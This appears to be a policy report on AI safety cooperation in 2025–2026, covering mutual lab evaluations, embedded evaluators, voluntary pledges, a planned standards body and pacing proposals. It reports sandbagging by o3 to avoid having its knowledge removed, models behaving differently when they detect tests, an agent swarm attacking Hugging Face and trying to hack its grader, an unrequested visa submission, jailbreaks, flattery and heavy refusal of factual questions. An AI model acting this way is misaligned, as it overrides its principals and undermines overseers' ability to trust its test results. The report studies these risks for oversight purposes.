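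In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. In another, OpenAI gave each model about 1,200 prompts, made up of 60 forbidden questions each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense, such as how people used to do something harmful. But when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

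The companies' models differed more on factual questions that they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of them, so they made few errors but were less useful. OpenAI's o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones. OpenAI then ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempted a model to deceive people or break rules. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, and the two companies' models differed little overall.

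Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Those two models were more willing to give detailed help with making drugs and biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

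Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than its rival's. OpenAI had developed almost all of its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. They were also deliberately extreme and could not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

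The exercise was shallow compared with the embedded evaluations that began in 2026. It covered only models already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, before the results came out. But it showed that rivals could test each other's models. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward and thought common testing software would make another round easier.

A second round of testing has been slow to come. Soon after the first tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later nearly agreed to test each other's models again. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google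 for weeks. He thought they needed no exemption from competition law to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). If he is right, competition law is not preventing a second exchange.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempted break-ins, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. A company that discovers a jailbreak, for example, can warn the others before criminals try it on their models.

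A company gives up little by sending a warning like this, since the warning does not make a rival's model more capable. It gives away more if it reveals what its next model can do. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if anything, members share about capabilities. Unlike INPO, which grades nuclear plants, the Forum does not grade its members' safety.

Governments have had earlier access to some models. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. On the American institute's set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 and the best of the earlier models solved 14. The American institute also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts. Neither institute had the power to delay a release.

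An international network of such institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members, has focused on how to test models. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In the second, institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people still had to check the automatic graders' work.

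A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software. The institutes tested them for fraud, leaks of private information and hacking. An agent that doesn't complete a fraud may have refused or may have lacked the skill to finish, so testers had to check the record of its actions as well as the outcome.

These exercises resemble the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which two governments tested their instruments on the same explosions. The exercises make it easier for countries to trust one another's results later. But anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so no developer had to reveal a secret.

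### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computer systems without being asked to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. The behaviour arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model its staff are using.

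In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The rest of his plan concerns slowing down, and he described admitting evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to do so.

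Within a week, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to Hugging Face.

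METR's six-person team has company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can remove sensitive information that falls within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture earns much of its income by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in the success of the companies it evaluates.

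METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from outside, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some of these reviews were critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a survey of how people used its models. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the way it framed the questions.

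Deeper access produced more specific findings. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the factor just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version could easily have thought the factor was much lower.

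The public still saw little of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their work. This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how one company automated its research would help its rivals do the same. METR could at least say that Anthropic had removed material and describe in general terms what was missing.

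### OpenAI's narrower programme

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at the company too. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that they should give the company time to fix problems before making them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November.

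| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would show it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
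| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

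Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

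Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's safety measures to attract staff and customers. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei published it, but two months later had copied only part of the practice.

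Other companies made a weaker promise, to work with external auditors or evaluators, when they signed the White House accord covered in the next section. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be a principle of AI legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect every rival to admit them voluntarily.

### The example of bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners permanently at the biggest national banks. The examiners can demand records, and the regulator can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. Examiners generally keep their findings secret, whereas METR can publish its conclusions.

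The examiners' record is mixed. In 2012, the office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders there lost more than $6 billion on complex bets. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from the office, and that the office had missed warning signs in the information it did have. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. A Federal Reserve review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act.

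AI evaluators are in a weaker position in both respects. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. The last objection is the most serious. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would make METR's judgement more reliable, but Anthropic could still ignore it.

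### Could developers stop here?

Even a very good system of shared evaluation would leave a developer free to release a model that failed. METR's finding in May did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, nor did its view in November that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. The industry bodies in the last section that changed their members' behaviour had either the power to impose penalties or a regulator's backing. Evaluators currently have neither, although a bad report could drive away a company's customers or lead legislators to act.

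Tests of AI models are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also notice that they are in a test and behave differently. In one of OpenAI's 2025 scenarios, o3 was led to believe that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored highly. Its chain of thought included a plan to answer some questions wrongly and score exactly 50 per cent.

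Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations, but it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1 per cent of runs. If they ran a scenario 100 times, as OpenAI did, they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

More realistic tests make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. The institute built it on Petri, a testing program that Anthropic had released publicly. Embedded evaluators can go further by examining how a model behaved while doing real work for the company's staff, so their findings depend less on whether a test fooled the model.

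Supporters of shared evaluation have a good reply to the charge that it binds nobody. Developers cannot hold back together unless each knows roughly what the others are doing, and evaluators can tell them. In the first section's assurance game, developer A should take care if it is more than 50 per cent confident that B will too. Suppose that A starts at 40 per cent, and that an evaluator inside B would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if B were racing and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. If the evaluator reports no problem, A's confidence should rise to

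(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75 per cent,

so A takes care. If the evaluator had such narrow access that it would catch B only 20 per cent of the time, the same report would raise A's confidence to just 43 per cent, and A would still race. The disputes over internal messages and conversations with staff therefore matter for cooperation between companies as well as for public scrutiny.

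This reply supports using shared evaluation as the basis for an agreement, but not in place of one. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race no matter how much it trusted B. Accurate information could also make matters worse if A learned from it that B was further ahead than A had thought. The later section on pacing examines this possibility with a formal model.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other was keeping a shared promise without revealing how either one trains its models. For this to work, the companies would need to agree on what they were promising, give METR comparable access to check it, and let METR report a breach even when the evidence was confidential.

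Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and what they should be able to see. Governments could help most by barring a company from removing its evaluators because it dislikes their findings.

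## Voluntary pledges, the White House accord and a planned standards authority

Since 2023, leading AI developers have made three main sets of safety promises to governments, which give evaluators something to check the companies against. If small steps lead to larger ones on their own, each set should demand more than the one before.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
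|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| **Main promise** | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report what they can do | Publish risk limits and hold back models that exceed them | Set up internal controls and have others check them |
| **Deadline** | None | February 2025 | None at first, later December 2026 and January 2027 |
| **Outside checks** | Some testing by outside experts | Optional | An independent auditor or evaluator |
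| **Penalty** | None | None | None |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing their models, protecting the model weights, sharing information about risks, rewarding people who reported flaws, and labeling AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

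The promises about particular models covered only future ones, and at first only those more powerful than any in the industry. A company slightly behind the leaders could have released one model after another without having to test any of them. The companies that signed in September accepted a stricter version, which covered any new model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 scoring zero. A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Companies have good reason to keep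 security measures private, so the 17 per cent probably understates what they did, but a promise gives rivals little reassurance if outsiders cannot check whether it was kept.

Within a week of the pledges, four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers still exchange warnings. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which made part of the voluntary promise a legal duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order invited developers to give security agencies early access to models that are especially good at hacking, but it gave officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

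### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. In its framework, each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. This promise went much further than those of 2023, because keeping it could mean giving up a product.

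The frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then, the number of signatories had risen to 20. METR counted 12 published policies in March, including a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The draft covered only future models, and xAI released the final version in August, about three months later than it had said it would. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories that had published no policy.

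The companies also chose their own limits and could change them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors carried on. Askell and colleagues included this loss from taking care alone in their inequality.

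Vague wording also made one dispute hard to settle. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its models' risks, and Google said it had kept the promise. The signatories had set no deadline for these reports.

California's legislature gave part of the Seoul agreement legal force. Under a law signed in September 2025, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Several companies were already publishing frameworks, which helped legislators show that the requirement was practical. The law still lets each company choose its own limits.

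### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges, were not among the signatories.

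Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **Internal checks.** A separate team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
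3. **Outside assessment.** An independent auditor or evaluator examines the same controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now, the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the same day he promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

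The accord requires more checking than the Seoul commitments but less action afterwards. Every signatory accepts an outside assessor, which was optional in Seoul, but none of the four layers obliges a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The assessor also has a narrow task, which is to judge whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord's wording as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Weak controls can therefore pass if the company intended them to do very little. The audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness.

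The board committees will also vary in independence. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

### What has happened since the signing

Trump gave oversight of the accord to a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or failure to correct them. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs will build a system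 for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On 3 December, the companies and the task force added deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before they have standards to audit against.

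Reporters have disagreed about how firm these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Even without a known penalty, a deadline is useful because journalists and legislators can easily see whether a company has met it. The 2023 pledges had no dates for them to check.

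Meeting the new deadlines will take much more work for some signatories than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators by mid-November, so hiring an auditor may take them little extra work. A company without one will have to find an assessor within weeks and give it access to sensitive systems. By the measure of depth used earlier, the accord will probably most affect the companies that had done least. That would be worthwhile, because a developer's willingness to take care depends on what its least careful rival is doing.

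Newer pledges do not always commit companies to more than earlier ones did. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland. The ten principles include a promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and an auditor would struggle to test a company against them.

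### When a company chooses its own auditor

Under the accord, companies hire the people who will assess them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how this can distort the results. Factories there had to have their pollution audited by outsiders, whom they chose and paid themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors found only 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent were.

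For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a company has an AI model under control. But a vaguer standard gives an auditor more room to please a client, so the problem could be worse in AI. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, which would add little to their costs. The planned standards authority would be an obvious body to make the assignments.

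### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body in July 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with its two rivals, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is FINRA, which polices American securities dealers.

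*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as The Information reported it in late September. The founders first wanted the body to have federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and were considering several well-known people for chief executive.

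The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. These functions would fill gaps in the accord. A common test would make companies' results comparable, and certification could keep out auditors who lack the necessary skill or depend too heavily on a client. However, if the authority opens in 2027, the accord's signatories will already have hired their first auditors before it can certify any.

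The plan left open what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and who would belong. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the three companies behind the plan, and Zuckerberg has distanced Meta from calls to slow down. Starting with three willing companies fits the 1998 argument by Downs and colleagues that a small group can write stricter rules. But the three would bear burdens that their rivals avoid, so they will want to know early how the others will be brought in.

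The authority could build its standards on existing work. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is working with developers on technical practices that could later become formal standards. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements. Its help could improve the standards and make it harder for three companies to write them entirely around their own products.

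### Would it hurt small developers?

Complying with a standard takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Suppose testing and audits cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that spends $100 million. Large companies could therefore gain from expensive rules even if the rules did not improve safety.

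The authority could easily fix part of this problem by exempting everyone below the frontier. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold like this needs regular revision, since smaller developers can eventually build what only the largest could build before.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a complaint that is harder to answer. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model after an accident, but a developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model. If the standards required monitoring or a way to withdraw a model, no open model could comply, and companies that sell access to closed models would have written rules that exclude their competitors from the market.

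Supporters of common standards can reply that testing before release matters more for an open model because the release is irreversible. That seems right, but it justifies a demanding test rather than a rule about how a developer must distribute its model. The authority could define an unacceptable level of danger and let each developer show how it stays below that level. It could also give developers of open models some votes.

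### Could it take the place of a law?

As the first section noted, a weak code might lead legislators to drop a stronger bill, and the accord's politics give some reason to worry about this. Trump presented self-policing as a reason not to regulate, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the agreement as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Some supporters like it for that reason. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and calls it in many ways a positive step.

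But the three companies asked for federal oversight of their standards body and did not get it. In the autumn of 2026, the realistic alternative to a private standards body was probably to have none. The accord also hasn't ended the pressure for legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their ideas for regulation, and in December Bill Gates asked Congress for a separate AI regulator.

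The risk will grow after January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and a serious law becomes more likely. Companies could then point to the authority as evidence that a law is unnecessary. The founders could guard against this by writing into the authority's charter that it will submit to a public regulator as soon as one exists. The 2023 pledges, which the signatories said would last until regulations on the same issues came into force, are a modest precedent.

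### Should companies police themselves at all?

Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. The records of Responsible Care and of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, give their view plenty of support.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing in place of a regulator controlled by the White House. His worry about political control is reasonable, because a president could use the power to approve models to favour one company or punish another. But public oversight can be protected from White House control. A court could hear appeals, or Congress could create a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The companies' plan avoids political control by leaving the government out, so no public body could step in if the authority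 became too friendly to its members.

### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In most cases, courts compare the harm an agreement does to competition with the benefits it brings. But if the agreement is to fix prices or limit output, they usually condemn it without weighing any benefits.

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have to wait for better products, and none of the three would have to worry about losing them to the other two in the meantime. A court could see that as a limit on output even if the companies sincerely wanted time for safety work. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether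 this was true, because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could decide otherwise.

Common testing rules are easier to defend because they leave companies free to compete. Each company still decides what to build, what to charge and when to release a model that has passed. Customers also learn something useful about what they are buying. A 2004 law requires courts to weigh the benefits when someone sues a standards body, and it limits damages if the body has notified the government of its work. These protections do not cover the companies that take part.

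Companies can still abuse a standards process. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model safety code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company sued over the vote was not immune from competition law. A closed-model developer that filled the authority's committees to keep out open models could face a similar lawsuit.

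Rivals can also break the law by agreeing not to exceed a standard. The European Commission accepts that carmakers may cooperate on technical questions, but in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI companies should therefore treat a common test as a minimum and leave one another free to be more careful.

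A testing requirement can slow developers just as an agreed delay would, for example if the authority required four months of tests for every frontier model. The authority could defend that rule by publishing evidence that the tests take that long and by shortening them when better methods became available. Its defence would be much weaker if executives had first chosen four months and then looked for tests to fill the time. Members should also avoid telling each other their release dates, since a standards body does not need to circulate them.

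If the authority expelled a company and the remaining members then persuaded customers to avoid it, the company could also accuse them of an illegal boycott. FINRA faces much less of this risk because it acts under a federal law. The authority could reduce the risk with clear rules, fair hearings and judges who do not work for competitors.

The government could remove much of the uncertainty without a new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a legal defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020. An agreement on AI would need an administration willing to sponsor it and officials to supervise the meetings. Companies would be unwise to agree on a slower pace without an exemption, though OpenAI's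 policy chief may well be right that they can discuss safety without one.

### How the plan compares with FINRA and INPO

The planned authority least resembles FINRA in the areas where FINRA is strongest. It would start without a regulator's backing, which both the NASD and the nuclear industry's INPO had. It also has no known equivalent of the trade discounts that drew securities dealers into the NASD. In both respects, it would resemble Responsible Care.

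The authority would have one advantage over the early Responsible Care programme if it certified auditors from the start. A failed audit would still change little unless the company lost something by ignoring it. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month, and delaying a model to fix a failed test would cost it $1 billion. If it releases the model anyway, it loses its certificate for a month. If 5 per cent of its sales go to rivals as a result, it loses $250 million and has no financial reason to wait. If 30 per cent go, it loses $1.5 billion and does better to fix the model first.

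Governments could bring the authority closer to the higher figure by buying only from certified developers. Insurers could help by charging uncertified developers more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with badly rated plants. Neither step requires a licensing law, and both would give Meta, xAI and others a reason to join, much as the trade discounts did for securities dealers.

The founders will also have to decide how to change the rules. If all three must agree, any one of them can block a stricter test that its own next model might fail, and every new member will have the same veto. The ozone treaty avoided this by letting a large majority tighten existing controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily accept such a rule now, before any of them knows whose model will fail first.

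## An agreed limit on the pace of AI development

Outside evaluators can tell one developer whether another is racing, but the developers first have to agree on what counts as racing. An agreement on pacing would define that, and it would slow development without stopping it. People outside the industry had suggested slowing AI down since at least 2023, and in the summer of 2026 the idea gained wide support inside the companies.

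### The employees' statement and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to back international work on technology and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By mid-September the statement had 1,386 signatories, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

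The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but they left open whether and when to use them and did not commit to any action themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a way that showed what the signatories were worried about. By Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm behaving as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

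That is one executive's forecast, and such a swarm would have to beat defenders who also have capable AI. Amodei's stronger point is that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so better management at OpenAI alone would not remove the danger.

### From a three-step plan to a proposed law

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

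1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. The actual slowdown depended on other companies, and on government help with competition law.

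Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

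On 30 November, he published an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outside testers can block a model's release or its training.
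3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered by the law has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Beyond certain levels of capability, a company may not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

This would go much further than the White House accord, which never requires a company to hold back a model. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) supports him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

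### What a waiting period would achieve

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if people were six model generations away from losing control, six waits would gain them 84 days.

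The gain could be even smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose research would go twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that would have taken seven days with the new one, so the company would lose only seven days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 45.

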